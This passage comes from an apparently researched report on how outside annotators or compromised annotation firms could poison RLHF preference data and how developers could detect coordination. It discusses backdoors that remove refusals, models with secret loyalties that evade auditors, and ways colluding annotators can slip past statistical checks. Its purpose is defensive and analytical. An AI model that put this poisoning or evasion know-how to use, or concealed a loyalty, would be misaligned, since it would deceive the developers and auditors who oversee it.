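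The random-annotator picture from Wojtowicz and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much such shares can change general behaviour. Suppose 73% of labels favour one kind of answer, and an annotator with 4% of the labels on every subject starts always choosing the other kind. The figure falls to about 70%, a change most users would never notice. An annotator with 0.04% of the labels would lower it by about 0.03 percentage points.

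AI feedback can increase one person's influence. In the earlier hypothetical dataset, someone who made 4% of the outside comparisons used to train the judge model would account for 1,600 of its 50,000 training comparisons, or 3.2%. Their direct share of the final million pairs would be only 0.8%, but if the judge picked up a bias from them, it could pass it on to 700,000 further choices.

### Why laboratory thresholds are only a rough guide

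A 4% share exceeds a 2% threshold, but the two are only loosely comparable because most of these experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters and a few tens of thousands of preference pairs. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, and 5% of that would be 70,000. Someone who labelled 200 pairs a day would need 350 working days to produce that many. A narrow backdoor may require a number of pairs in the hundreds whatever the size of the dataset, in which case the comparison should use the number of pairs instead of the percentage.

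Larger models are not necessarily safer. PoisonBench found no reliable benefit from size, and in the PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, only the smallest model resisted. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the current frontier.

Many of the attackers in these papers also have powers that an ordinary annotator lacks. Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues let the attacker search the whole dataset for the most useful labels to flip, whereas an annotator sees only the pairs that the firm sends. This advantage doesn't always matter. Rando and Tramèr's attack worked about as well when they poisoned random conversations as when they poisoned only the most harmful ones. But their attacker had to put a trigger into prompts, which an annotator can do only if the interface lets annotators write prompts. Anthropic's early annotators wrote the prompt and then ranked the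 answers, and Rando and Tramèr copied that arrangement. A developer can prevent most of the backdoor attacks described here by supplying its own prompts, and can weaken the rest by collecting several people's labels for each pair.

Developers keep training their models after any one batch of preference data. Sanderson and colleagues found that DPO or PPO on clean data reduced a backdoor from the fine-tuning stage almost to zero. Later poisoned data could bring it back, which suggests that the clean training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A backdoor planted through DPO survived a later PPO stage, but 5% of the data for that stage was also poisoned. They didn't test poisoned preference data followed by only clean training, which is probably the most useful experiment still to run for a developer worried about outside annotators.

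### Tone, refusals and hidden loyalties

The most worrying aim would be to make a model secretly serve someone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. According to the paper, people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models in ways that evade auditors who see only the model's answers. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. But someone who controls all of a model's training has far more power over it than an annotator does, so these cases don't show that preference labels could produce a secret loyalty.

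An annotator who chooses between a model's answers can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. Suppose an annotator labels 8,000 pairs and wants a warmer tone. If one answer is noticeably warmer in half of the pairs, they have 4,000 chances to reward warmth. If they instead want the model to favour a particular company, and it already does so in one answer out of 1,000, only about 16 of their pairs will include such an answer. The experiments that succeeded with few poisoned examples used at least 100, and most used several hundred.

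Instilling real loyalty to a patron would be harder still. The model would have to recognise when the patron's interests were at stake, act on them in situations the annotator never saw, and behave normally when someone was checking. A model not already trained to do this would hardly ever show such behaviour in a pair of ordinary answers, so the annotator would have almost nothing to reward.

The experimental results are consistent with this. RankPoison changed the length of answers. The attacks that used triggers stopped models from refusing requests, which is relatively easy because a model can already comply and has only been trained not to. Ratings alone made a model write insecure code, which it could have learned from its original training text, but mostly failed to make it repeat invented facts. Baumgärtner and colleagues got a model to speak well or badly of a chosen organisation,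 which is perhaps the closest any of these studies came to creating a loyalty. But they had to supply the answers themselves, and the model did not hide the bias.

Annotators who only choose between answers therefore seem unlikely to be able to instil a complex hidden loyalty, though they could plausibly shift a model's tone, emphasis or willingness to refuse. Annotators who also write prompts, ideal answers or rubrics are a more serious concern. A contractor who writes a rubric for political questions can specify which claims about a particular government a good answer should include, without having to wait for the model to produce them by chance.

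## How could coordinated annotators be detected?

Coordinated annotators can leave evidence in their labels, when several accounts make the same unusual choices, and in account records, such as shared devices or payment details. Researchers have good methods for finding large groups that corrupt many of the same items. A small group that corrupts a few labels on one subject could probably escape all of these methods. No published study appears to have planted coordinated annotators in real preference data to test this.

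### Counting shared departures

Two good annotators often agree because both usually pick the better answer. Agreement is stronger evidence of copying when both disagree with the majority of annotators. Suppose each disagrees with the majority on 25% of items. If they work independently, both disagree with it on 6.25% of items and both agree with it on 56.25%. If one copies everything from the other, these figures are 25% and 75%. Copying therefore makes them four times as likely to both disagree with the majority, but only 1.33 times as likely to both agree with it.

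Exam authorities have long used similar reasoning to catch cheats. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, studied tests that count identical answers and calculate how likely such a count would be without copying. If two independent students have a probability π(i) of giving the same answer to question i, then

expected matches = sum of π(i)

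variance = sum of π(i) × (1 - π(i))

If these probabilities are known, flagging pairs with unusually many matches is the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate. In practice, the examiner has to estimate them. When Romero and colleagues compared several methods on data from 12 Colombian school exams, the best one accounted for each student's ability and the characteristics of each question.

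The same formulas work for joint departures. Suppose two annotators label the same 200 items, each with two possible answers. Each annotator departs from the consensus on 25% of the items, and they depart together on 30 items. If all the items are equally difficult, we'd expect 200 × 0.25² = 12.5 joint departures. But if half the items are easy and each annotator departs on 5% of those, and half are hard and each departs on 45% of those, we'd expect 100 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.45² = 20.5 joint departures, even though each annotator still departs on 25% overall.

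| Items | Expected joint departures | Standard deviation | How far out 30 lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equally difficult | 12.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 standard deviations |
| Half easy, half hard | 20.5 | 4.05 | 2.3 standard deviations |

An investigator who ignored item difficulty would be almost certain that these two annotators were copying, when they may only have gotten the same hard items wrong.

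Testing every pair of annotators would also produce many false flags. By chance, about 1% of honest pairs would be at least 2.3 standard deviations above the expected number of joint departures. A pool of 1,000 annotators contains 499,500 pairs, so if every pair shared 200 such items, the test would flag about 5,000 honest pairs. To keep the chance of even one false flag at 5%, the developer would have to set the threshold at about 5.2 standard deviations. A pair would then need more than 40 joint departures to be flagged. Each annotator makes only about 50 departures in total, so the test would catch only people who copy nearly everything.

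Coordination is much easier to detect when two annotators share more items. With 2,000 shared items and the same mix of difficulty, we'd expect 205 joint departures from an independent pair, with a standard deviation of 12.8. A pair that departed together at the same rate as before would have 300, which is 7.4 standard deviations above the expected number.

A developer can also test fewer pairs. In Colombia, when an exam room has many flagged students, the authorities make everyone in it retake the exam under stricter supervision. Because the rooms are set before anyone looks at the answers, investigators don't have to search every possible combination of students. Shared devices or referrals can define groups of annotators in advance in the same way. If such records link 200 pairs of accounts, a test at 2.3 standard deviations would flag about two honest pairs by chance instead of 5,000.

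Romero and colleagues treat a match as a reason to look further, not as proof, partly because students with similar schooling tend to give similar answers. Preference data is in one respect weaker evidence than exam answers, because two students who both get a question wrong can still choose different wrong options, while two annotators who both reject the expected answer in a pair must choose the same alternative. Developers could recover some of this detail by keeping the ratings of preference strength, which Lambert says they usually reduce to a win or loss.

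### When the group changes the consensus

If a coordinated group casts enough votes to change the consensus, honest annotators will appear to be the ones who disagree with it. This is a problem even for Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, the standard way to estimate which annotators are reliable.

Their model describes each annotator by a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. For a choice between two answers, the table needs only two numbers: how often the annotator picks the first answer when it is better, and how often they pick the second when that is better. The developer knows neither the error rates nor the true labels, so the model estimates them together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out the usual algorithm, called expectation maximization:

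1. Start with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guess to estimate their error rates.
3. Recalculate how likely each label is to be true, giving more weight to annotators with low estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest version, where an annotator is right with the same probability p on every item, their vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 - p)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0 for someone who guesses at random. Weighting votes this way usually improves on majority voting. On one dataset with 39 annotators and 108 items, it cut the error rate from 21% to 12%.

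The model assumes that annotators' answers are statistically independent given the true answer. A coordinated group can exploit this assumption. In an invented example, four honest annotators are each right 70% of the time, while three accounts under common control always enter the same answer, which is right half the time.

| | True accuracy | First estimate | Final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
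| Each honest annotator | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Each controlled account | 50% | 88% | 100% |

The three accounts need only one honest annotator to agree with them to win the first majority vote, so they usually match the majority and look accurate. The algorithm then gives them a combined weight of 5.9, against 2.0 for the four honest annotators, so their answer wins every item from then on. The algorithm is right only 50% of the time, while the majority voting it is meant to improve on would have been right about 62% of the time. It also estimates that the controlled accounts are always right and that the honest annotators do no better than chance.

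*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) reports a similar effect in simulations with 60 annotators. The simulated colluders gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the number of colluders grew, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene method quickly fell to about 50%, while the accuracy of majority voting declined more gradually.

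Hostile participants who coordinate can do more damage than their number suggests. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) tested four methods from truth discovery, a field that reconciles conflicting claims from many sources, on data about who wrote which books. With up to ten hostile sources giving independent wrong answers, the four methods had a precision of 53% to 58%. When ten hostile sources gave the same wrong answer for each book, precision fell to between 1% and 23%. The paper promotes a rival system and uses its own versions of the four methods, but these versions closely matched published results on another dataset.

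Some truth-discovery methods are designed to detect copying while estimating the correct answers. This is difficult because recognising a shared error requires knowing the correct answer, and working out the correct answer requires knowing who is copying. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) applies one such method to crowd work, jointly estimating workers' accuracy and their dependence on one another.

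### Correlation that accuracy can't explain

It is possible to find dependent annotators without knowing any true labels. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, start from the covariance between each pair of annotators, which measures how far their labels rise and fall together. If we code one answer as +1 and the other as -1, and each answer is better equally often, the covariance between two independent annotators is

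(2p(1) - 1) × (2p(2) - 1)

where p(1) and p(2) are their accuracies. For annotators who are each right 80% of the time, this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

To test annotators 1 and 2, the method brings in two others, 3 and 4, and calculates

r(1,2) × r(3,4) - r(1,4) × r(3,2)

where r is the covariance. If all four are independent and right 80% of the time, both products are 0.36 × 0.36, so the result is zero. If annotators 1 and 2 always enter the same label, r(1,2) rises to 1 and the result is 0.36 - 0.13 = 0.23. The method adds up the absolute values of these results over all the other annotators to get a score for the pair, then clusters annotators whose scores with one another are high.

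Jaffe and colleagues tried this on a contest in which more than 100 algorithms looked for irregularities in DNA. The groups of dependent algorithms they found without the true labels resembled those they found with them. But the algorithms had answered a very large number of the same questions, which human annotators rarely do.

Traganitis and Giannakis developed a related method for detecting hostile annotators. It calculates how often each pair of annotators agrees. Independent annotators' agreement rates follow a fairly simple pattern, determined by their error rates and how common each answer is, so the method looks for a group that fits the pattern and a group that doesn't. This split alone doesn't show which group is honest, so the developer has to assume that most annotators are honest or name at least one trusted annotator.

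In the simulations, the method detected colluders almost perfectly when they corrupted some items and answered the rest correctly. It did worse when colluders also made ordinary, independent mistakes. When 30% of the annotators were colluders of this kind but corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put all the annotators in one group and detected no colluders.

Traganitis and Giannakis also planted simulated colluders in six real crowdsourcing datasets with between 39 and 269 annotators. The colluders corrupted 50% or 90% of the items, depending on the experiment, and the method usually produced more accurate final labels than the methods it was compared with. Here they reported only the accuracy of the labels, not how many colluders the method detected. Accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10% of the annotators were colluding, and a developer would probably face a group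 of that size or smaller. The datasets contained classification tasks with a known right answer, so the results may not carry over to preference data.

After finding a suspicious cluster, a developer can test it with gold questions. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that group similar workers and then test the groups this way. Pooling the results makes rare sabotage easier to find. An annotator who deliberately gets 2% of tasks wrong will probably get through 20 gold questions unnoticed. But if ten accounts follow the same plan and each gets 20 different questions, the chance that all 200 answers are free of deliberate errors is only about 2%. Honest mistakes would still hide some of the sabotage, so the developer would have to compare the group's error rate with that of other annotators. Giving each account different questions also stops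 the group from sharing what it knows about them.

### Evidence in the accounts

Account records can link people whose labels have little in common. A payment account or taxpayer number shared by several logins is fairly strong evidence that one person collects the money. Shared devices and network addresses are weaker evidence, since relatives and colleagues may share them. One person may also be switching between two accounts if one stops work whenever the other starts.

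None of these signals shows who chose the labels. The Kenyan who claimed to have 40 accounts would have produced many of these signals, even though each worker was apparently allowed to decide which answer was better. Annotation firms don't appear to publish how many coordinated groups such signals catch or how many honest people they flag.

Investigators of fake product reviews look for similar combinations of evidence, such as a group of accounts that repeatedly review the same products within a few days. Social networks have tried to find fake accounts through their connections. Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) explain in *Social Turing Tests* that most of these methods assume fake accounts mainly befriend one another because real users reject them. But a study of half a million fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, found that they rarely had links to each other. Coordinated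 annotators could likewise avoid referring one another, so a firm shouldn't treat the absence of referral links as evidence of independence.

Another method on Renren looked for accounts that sent many friend requests and had most of them rejected. It worked there because spammers needed friends before they could reach anyone. It would not work on Twitter, where spammers could message strangers. Similarly, a signal that works on one annotation platform may fail on another. For example, a burst of logins may be suspicious on a project with assigned hours, but it's normal on one where everyone rushes to claim new tasks.

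Wang and colleagues asked people to spot fake profiles from Renren and Facebook. Experts and American students did very well and made almost no false accusations. Paid crowdworkers missed more of the fakes but also made very few false accusations. Very few fake profiles fooled every group.

These results probably overstate how well the same approach would work for annotators. The Renren fakes were accounts the company had already caught, and the Facebook fakes were accounts with suspicious photographs that later disappeared from the site, so more skilful fakes may never have entered the test. The reviewers could also look through photographs and messages, while someone vetting annotators may have only a CV and an identity document.

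Half of the Renren test profiles were fake, which kept false accusations rare compared with correct ones. If only 1% of annotators were fake, reviewers who wrongly flagged 1% of honest annotators would accuse about as many honest annotators as fake ones, much as a strict screening check does.

### Vote rigging on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards are the closest public parallel to preference data. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, so anyone who wants to promote a model has a reason to cheat.

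*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports getting a program past the site's bot checks in October 2024 and having it cast a vote. In the paper's experiments on a dataset of about 55,000 votes, attackers who could contribute 10% of the votes for their model could change the rankings substantially. The site also compared each user's votes with past voting patterns, but it identified users by IP address, so someone with ten addresses would count as ten users, each with only a tenth of the suspicious votes.

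*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes limiting how many votes each account can cast in a given period and flagging accounts whose preferences differ from those of ordinary users. A limit forces an attacker to create more accounts, which costs money, but each account then leaves less evidence for detection. An annotation firm that capped labels per account would therefore need to compare accounts in groups.

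*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests such defences and finds that they miss some rigged votes. In the simplest attacks, the rigger votes for one model whenever it appears and abstains or declares a tie in every other match. A check for repeated votes can catch this, but the stricter the check, the more it interferes with normal voting. Comparing users' votes with past voting patterns caught two other strategies but had difficulty with a third.

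The researchers also tried discarding votes that conflicted with the two models' usual win rates against each other. This weakened the rigging, but the most effective attacks still raised the chosen model by more than six places. These attacks worked partly through votes on matches between other models, since every vote affects the overall ranking. Preference data has the same weakness, because a vote about one subject can affect a reward model's scores on another.

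A developer has some advantages over a public leaderboard because it can decide who labels what, require identification and give several accounts the same items. But a leaderboard's investigators know that an attacker probably wants to raise or lower a particular model's ranking, whereas a developer may not know what a hostile annotator is trying to change.

### Making detection possible

The tests require annotators to share enough items, and routine triple labelling doesn't provide that overlap. Suppose 1,000 annotators label 200,000 pairs of answers, with three people assigned at random to each pair. Each annotator labels 600 pairs and shares each one with two other annotators, which gives 1,200 overlaps spread across 999 people. Any two annotators share about 1.2 pairs on average, far fewer than the 200 in the worked example. If each pair gets only one label, annotators share no pairs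 and can't be compared.

Methods that combine information from many annotators can work with missing labels, but they still need some overlap in the items annotators label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* notes that one standard way of estimating the Dawid-Skene model needs groups of at least three annotators who have labelled enough of the same items.

A developer could instead have everyone label the same 200 extra pairs. For 1,000 annotators, this adds 200,000 labels to the original 600,000, an increase of a third. The developer could add far fewer labels by choosing 40 accounts that the records link, adding 40 random accounts for comparison, and giving all 80 the same 200 pairs. This adds 16,000 labels, or less than 3%. The comparison group shows how often unconnected annotators both choose the less common answer on those pairs.

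These overlap items, unlike gold questions, don't need a known right answer, so the developer can draw them from ordinary work and replace them often. This gives annotators little chance of recognising them.

Random assignment makes the results easier to interpret. If annotators choose their own tasks, people who are online at the same time may all get the same difficult batch and make the same mistakes. Random assignment also stops a group from choosing to label most of the pairs on one subject. Varying the order of tasks may discourage copying. Romero and colleagues found less copying in exam rooms where students worked on different parts of the test at the same time, though they caution that this wasn't a randomized experiment.

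The developer also needs a provenance record of which account, firm and batch produced each label. The record should include when the label was made and the annotator's original rating. A firm might deliver only prompts with chosen and rejected answers, which is enough for training but not for detecting coordination. If a firm gives the same annotator a new number in every batch, the developer can't build up evidence about that person across batches.

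Privacy makes it harder to link people across firms. Two firms could use the same secret key to turn each taxpayer number into a code, then send the developer only the codes. Matching codes would show that one person works for both firms without disclosing the number. This would make the headcount more accurate, but it wouldn't catch someone using several stolen identities.

### What the tests miss, and whom they wrongly flag

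Coordination on a rare subject may go undetected even when annotators label many of the same pairs. In the earlier made-up dataset, 1,000 of a million pairs concerned one disputed subject. Two accounts that share 200 random pairs would share, on average, only 0.2 pairs on that subject, so they could coordinate every label on it and still look independent.

A developer that knows which subject to worry about can give annotators more shared items on it. Suppose two independent annotators share 20 equally difficult items on the subject and each departs from the consensus on 25% of them. We'd expect 1.25 joint departures, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 70,000. But if the developer doesn't know the subject and tests 50 of them, it has to make almost 25 million comparisons among 1,000 annotators. Several hundred honest pairs of annotators would then reach eight joint departures by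 chance.

More data can't distinguish annotators who sincerely share a minority view from annotators who are coordinating. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data typically has no true label. Annotators who share a religion or a political outlook may disagree with the majority in the same way, on the same subjects where a developer would look for manipulation, and they would look even less independent if they all labeled more of the same items.

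Kairam and Heer used the same clustering for a different purpose, to find systematic disagreements between groups of workers and the themes behind them, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021). A developer that wants to represent the public should keep such groups' labels. Removing every flagged annotator could shift the labels in one direction, as happened when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators.

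Shared working conditions can also lead unconnected annotators to make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that conditions during labelling may systematically affect annotators' choices, and that developers should test for this. For example, if a firm cuts the time allowed for each task, the developer could compare its labels from before and after the change, and check whether labels from other firms changed too.

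Some of the correlation between independent annotators' errors comes from the items they label. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes an earlier model, EBCC, that divides each true label into subtypes and allows workers to make similar errors within a subtype. In preference data, one subtype might be pairs where the better answer is also the shorter one. Annotators who tend to favour longer answers would all do badly on these pairs, and a model that allowed for this would be less likely to flag their shared errors as coordination.

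Shared chatbot use is easier to check. A developer could ask several popular chatbots to judge the overlap items and see whether the suspicious accounts' departures match one chatbot's choices. A close match would suggest the annotators had consulted that chatbot, but it wouldn't prove they were otherwise independent, because one person running ten accounts might also use a chatbot to save time.

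## How does an annotation firm's jurisdiction create a risk of compromise?

A government with authority over an annotation firm could probably force it to hand over a developer's prompts, rubrics and annotator records, and the developer might never find out. It is much less clear whether any government could lawfully order the firm to change labels. Owners, subcontractors and hackers can also compromise a firm, wherever it is based. Anyone who controls the firm can bypass the annotators, so comparing annotators may reveal nothing.

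### Five locations, and who has power in each

A firm may be registered in one country, have owners in another, use subcontractors and annotators in several more, and store its data somewhere else.

| Location | Who could apply pressure | What they could obtain | How they could affect labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Courts, police and intelligence agencies there | Contracts, customers' names, stored data | By an order to managers |
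| Owners | Parent company or investors, and their own governments | Rubrics and customers' plans | By replacing managers or changing their instructions |
| Subcontractors | Local officials, or the subcontractor's owners | Prompts and guidelines for its share of the work | By instructing a whole office |
| Workers | Local officials, employers or criminals | Whatever appears on their screens | Through their own choices, one task at a time |
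| Data | The government where the servers are, technical staff, hackers | Possibly everything the firm stores | By editing finished files |

A thief only has to read the preference data once, which doesn't affect the quality of the labels. Someone who wants to bias a model has to change enough labels on the right subject, either through the annotators or in the stored files.

Editing a firm's finished files gives access to far more data than directing its individual annotators. Suppose a firm supplies half of a developer's outside labels, and outside labels make up 20% of all its preference pairs, so the firm supplies 10% of the pairs. If a tenth of the firm's annotators live in a state that wants to bias the model, and they work at the same rate as the rest, they supply 1% of the pairs. If the state can direct one in ten of them, it controls 0.1% of the pairs. Someone who can edit the firm's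 finished files could alter any of the 10%.

Edits to finished files would also be hard to notice. Suppose an insider flips 1% of the labels at random, and the developer has other people rejudge some of the pairs. If they normally agree with the original label 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's annotators did with one another, agreement would fall to about 72.5%. The developer would have to recheck roughly 37,000 pairs before a drop that small reached two standard deviations, even if it knew the normal rate exactly. Comparing annotators' accounts wouldn't help, because the flips would affect everyone's labels equally.

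In the Atlantic Council report *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) finds that established security practices such as encryption and access controls deal with many risks to AI data but are inadequate against poisoning. Access controls can keep a stranger from editing a file, but they can't detect a false preference entered by an authorised annotator. Sherman recommends that developers "Know Your Supplier" by checking that every company in the chain protects against poisoning as well as the risks that established practices address.

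An annotation firm's country of registration is the easiest location to check, but it can be misleading because another country may still have power over the firm. Manus, an AI agent startup, began in China, moved to Singapore and closed its Chinese business. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that China's economic planning regulator nevertheless blocked its sale to Meta, and the companies unwound a deal worth as much as $2.5 billion. The regulator treated the technology as Chinese despite the move because Chinese engineers had developed it in China. The case is only a partial parallel, since Manus isn't an annotation firm and blocking a sale is different from demanding data.

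### What governments can lawfully demand

A firm can refuse a bribe or report a threat, but it may have to obey a legal order and keep the order secret from its customers.

Chinese law can require organisations to disclose data to the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. Article 35 of the Data Security Law (2021) covers data specifically, and requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect it for national security or criminal investigations.

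Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law might require an annotation firm to obey an order to alter labels, because it doesn't define assistance or limit it to providing information. A narrower reading would confine the duty to gathering intelligence, which doesn't include falsifying a product. In 2019 China's premier, Li Keqiang, denied that the government asks companies to spy on other countries. Outsiders can't easily check that denial, because the law requires firms to keep intelligence work secret.

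Australia's Assistance and Access Act (2018) lets police and intelligence agencies require technical help from "designated communications providers". These include anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one end-user in Australia, so an annotation platform with Australian users probably qualifies. A technical assistance notice requires help the provider can already give, while a technical capability notice can require it to build a new capability. Disclosing either notice without authorisation is punishable by up to five years in prison. Neither notice can replace a warrant, but either can require a firm to help carry one out, so the Act can clearly be used to make a firm disclose data.

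The Act also lets an agency demand that a firm modify the characteristics of a service or substitute one service for another. A creative lawyer might argue that this covers altering labels. The demand would still have to be reasonable and proportionate, and serve to enforce the law on serious crime or safeguard national security. The Act's best-known safeguard, a ban on building systemic weaknesses, concerns electronic protection such as encryption, so it might not protect a firm ordered to corrupt labels.

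Britain's Investigatory Powers Act (2016) applies to telecommunications operators, a term broad enough that it might cover an annotation platform. Warrants under the Act can require operators to help obtain communications and other data. The power closest to covering labels is the national security notice, which lets a minister require steps the minister considers necessary for national security, if they are proportionate and a judicial commissioner approves. The wording doesn't mention training data, and a commissioner might well refuse such an unusual use of the power.

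In the United States, courts can demand records from almost any company through subpoenas and search warrants. The CLOUD Act (2018) requires communications and cloud providers to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad, so using foreign servers may offer little protection. The closest thing to a power to make a firm change its labels is the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders that help them exercise their other powers. In 2016 the FBI used it to obtain an order that Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court settled how much work a company must do. An order to falsify labels would be harder to justify because it wouldn't help a court obtain evidence.

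None of these laws mentions altering training data. Differences in their wording probably matter less than whether a firm can challenge an order. American, British and Australian firms can go before judges who sometimes rule against the government. In China the Communist Party controls both the courts and the intelligence agencies, so a firm that believed Article 7 didn't cover false labels would have little chance of refusing an order to produce them. Any government can also pressure a firm illegally, and the text of its laws doesn't help in assessing that risk.

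### Rules for American buyers

The US Justice Department's data security rule, which took effect in April 2025, restricts deals that give certain foreign parties access to large amounts of sensitive personal data about Americans. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. An American company can still hire a firm in one of these countries, or a foreign firm at least half owned from one of them, but it must meet federal security requirements if the work gives the firm access to data the rule covers.

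Most preference data probably falls outside the rule, since an invented prompt about a nervous speaker, for example, contains no personal data. A batch of real users' conversations might be covered if it revealed health information about more than 10,000 Americans. The threshold for biometric identifiers is 1,000 people, so an annotation firm's face scans of its American annotators could fall under the rule more easily than the labels they produce. The rule restricts who can see data and does not ensure that the labels are honest.

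The US defence authorization act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, which must cover data poisoning among other supply chain risks. It also requires the department to exclude AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer. Neither provision restricts where a model's annotators may live, though the framework could lead to such a rule. An earlier law bars the department from contracting with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent, but an American contractor that sells data to Tencent can still work for the department.

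### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects apps to AI services. *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* (Mint) reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of the thousands of companies" affected and had brought in outside investigators. A Mercor spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customer or contractor data.

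Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the extortion group Lapsus$ said on 30 March it had taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including candidates' profiles, video interviews, source code and company secrets. The alleged price for a non-exclusive copy was $1 million, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor pays its contractors each day. TechCrunch saw a sample that referred to Slack messages and support tickets and included two videos, apparently of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The sample makes some theft very likely, but Kannegieter says it is unclear how much annotated data leaked.

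Meta stopped all work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach, according to two sources cited in Wired's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI kept its projects going. Its spokesperson told Wired that the breach didn't affect OpenAI users' data, but that the company was reviewing whether its own datasets had been exposed, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating. Contractors filed five lawsuits, some over the possible loss of Social Security numbers and addresses, Futurism reports.

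None of these reports alleges that anyone changed a label. Social Media Today wrote that the hack could have compromised data integrity, but gave no evidence that it had. Such a compromise is plausible because the outlet also reported that the hackers were believed to be after login credentials, and credentials that let someone read a dataset may also let them edit it.

Excluding foreign firms would not have prevented the breach, because Mercor has its headquarters in San Francisco and the hackers reached it through software that companies everywhere use. The breach also did little visible damage to Mercor's business. Meta had still not resumed work by July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year"). But Mercor's revenue for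 the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation. Its other customers may have judged the risk acceptable or had no comparable supplier.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Scale's other customers were now sending prompts and instructions to a firm almost half owned by a competitor. Checking Scale's country of registration would not have revealed the change, since both companies are American.

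*The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, by Buteau, cites a Reuters report that Google planned to end its work with Scale because rival developers worried about leaks. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that many other AI developers also stopped working with Scale. The reported fear was that Meta would learn how its rivals trained their models. Corrupting a rival's labels would have been much riskier for Meta. If one person at Scale had revealed it, Scale would probably have lost every remaining customer, and Meta's investment would probably have lost much of its value.

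For customers that stayed, the new owner mattered as much for accounts on Outlier, Scale's platform, as for Scale's own offices, though the annotators might not have noticed any change.

### Chinese and American annotation systems

*Global data empires*, by Wu, Muldoon and Xia, finds that China and the United States largely rely on separate annotation systems. The research on China included visits to 11 sites and 192 interviews between July 2019 and January 2024. American companies often send work abroad, to platforms or outsourcing firms, and the US government mostly lets them organise it as they like. Chinese companies do more of the work in-house or send it to smaller inland cities, a practice the paper calls "inland-sourcing".

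Much of the inland work is done at data labelling bases, which local governments and private companies often manage together. Typically a technology company sets up the base, while local partners secure subsidies, find workers and supervise them. Many of the workers are middle-aged women, people with disabilities, or students on placements from vocational schools. An official who wanted to influence labels at such a base might not need to invoke the National Intelligence Law, because the local government already helps to run it.

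If the systems are as separate as Wu and colleagues describe, few of the labels that train American models come from these bases. But their fieldwork ended before the recent boom in expert data, and their account of American companies is based on a review of earlier research.

More recent reporting shows a large trade in the other direction. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* names at least nine American data companies that it links to Chinese AI developers. Forbes estimates that China's six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with such companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces that figure to two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, and the share spent on preference data is unknown.

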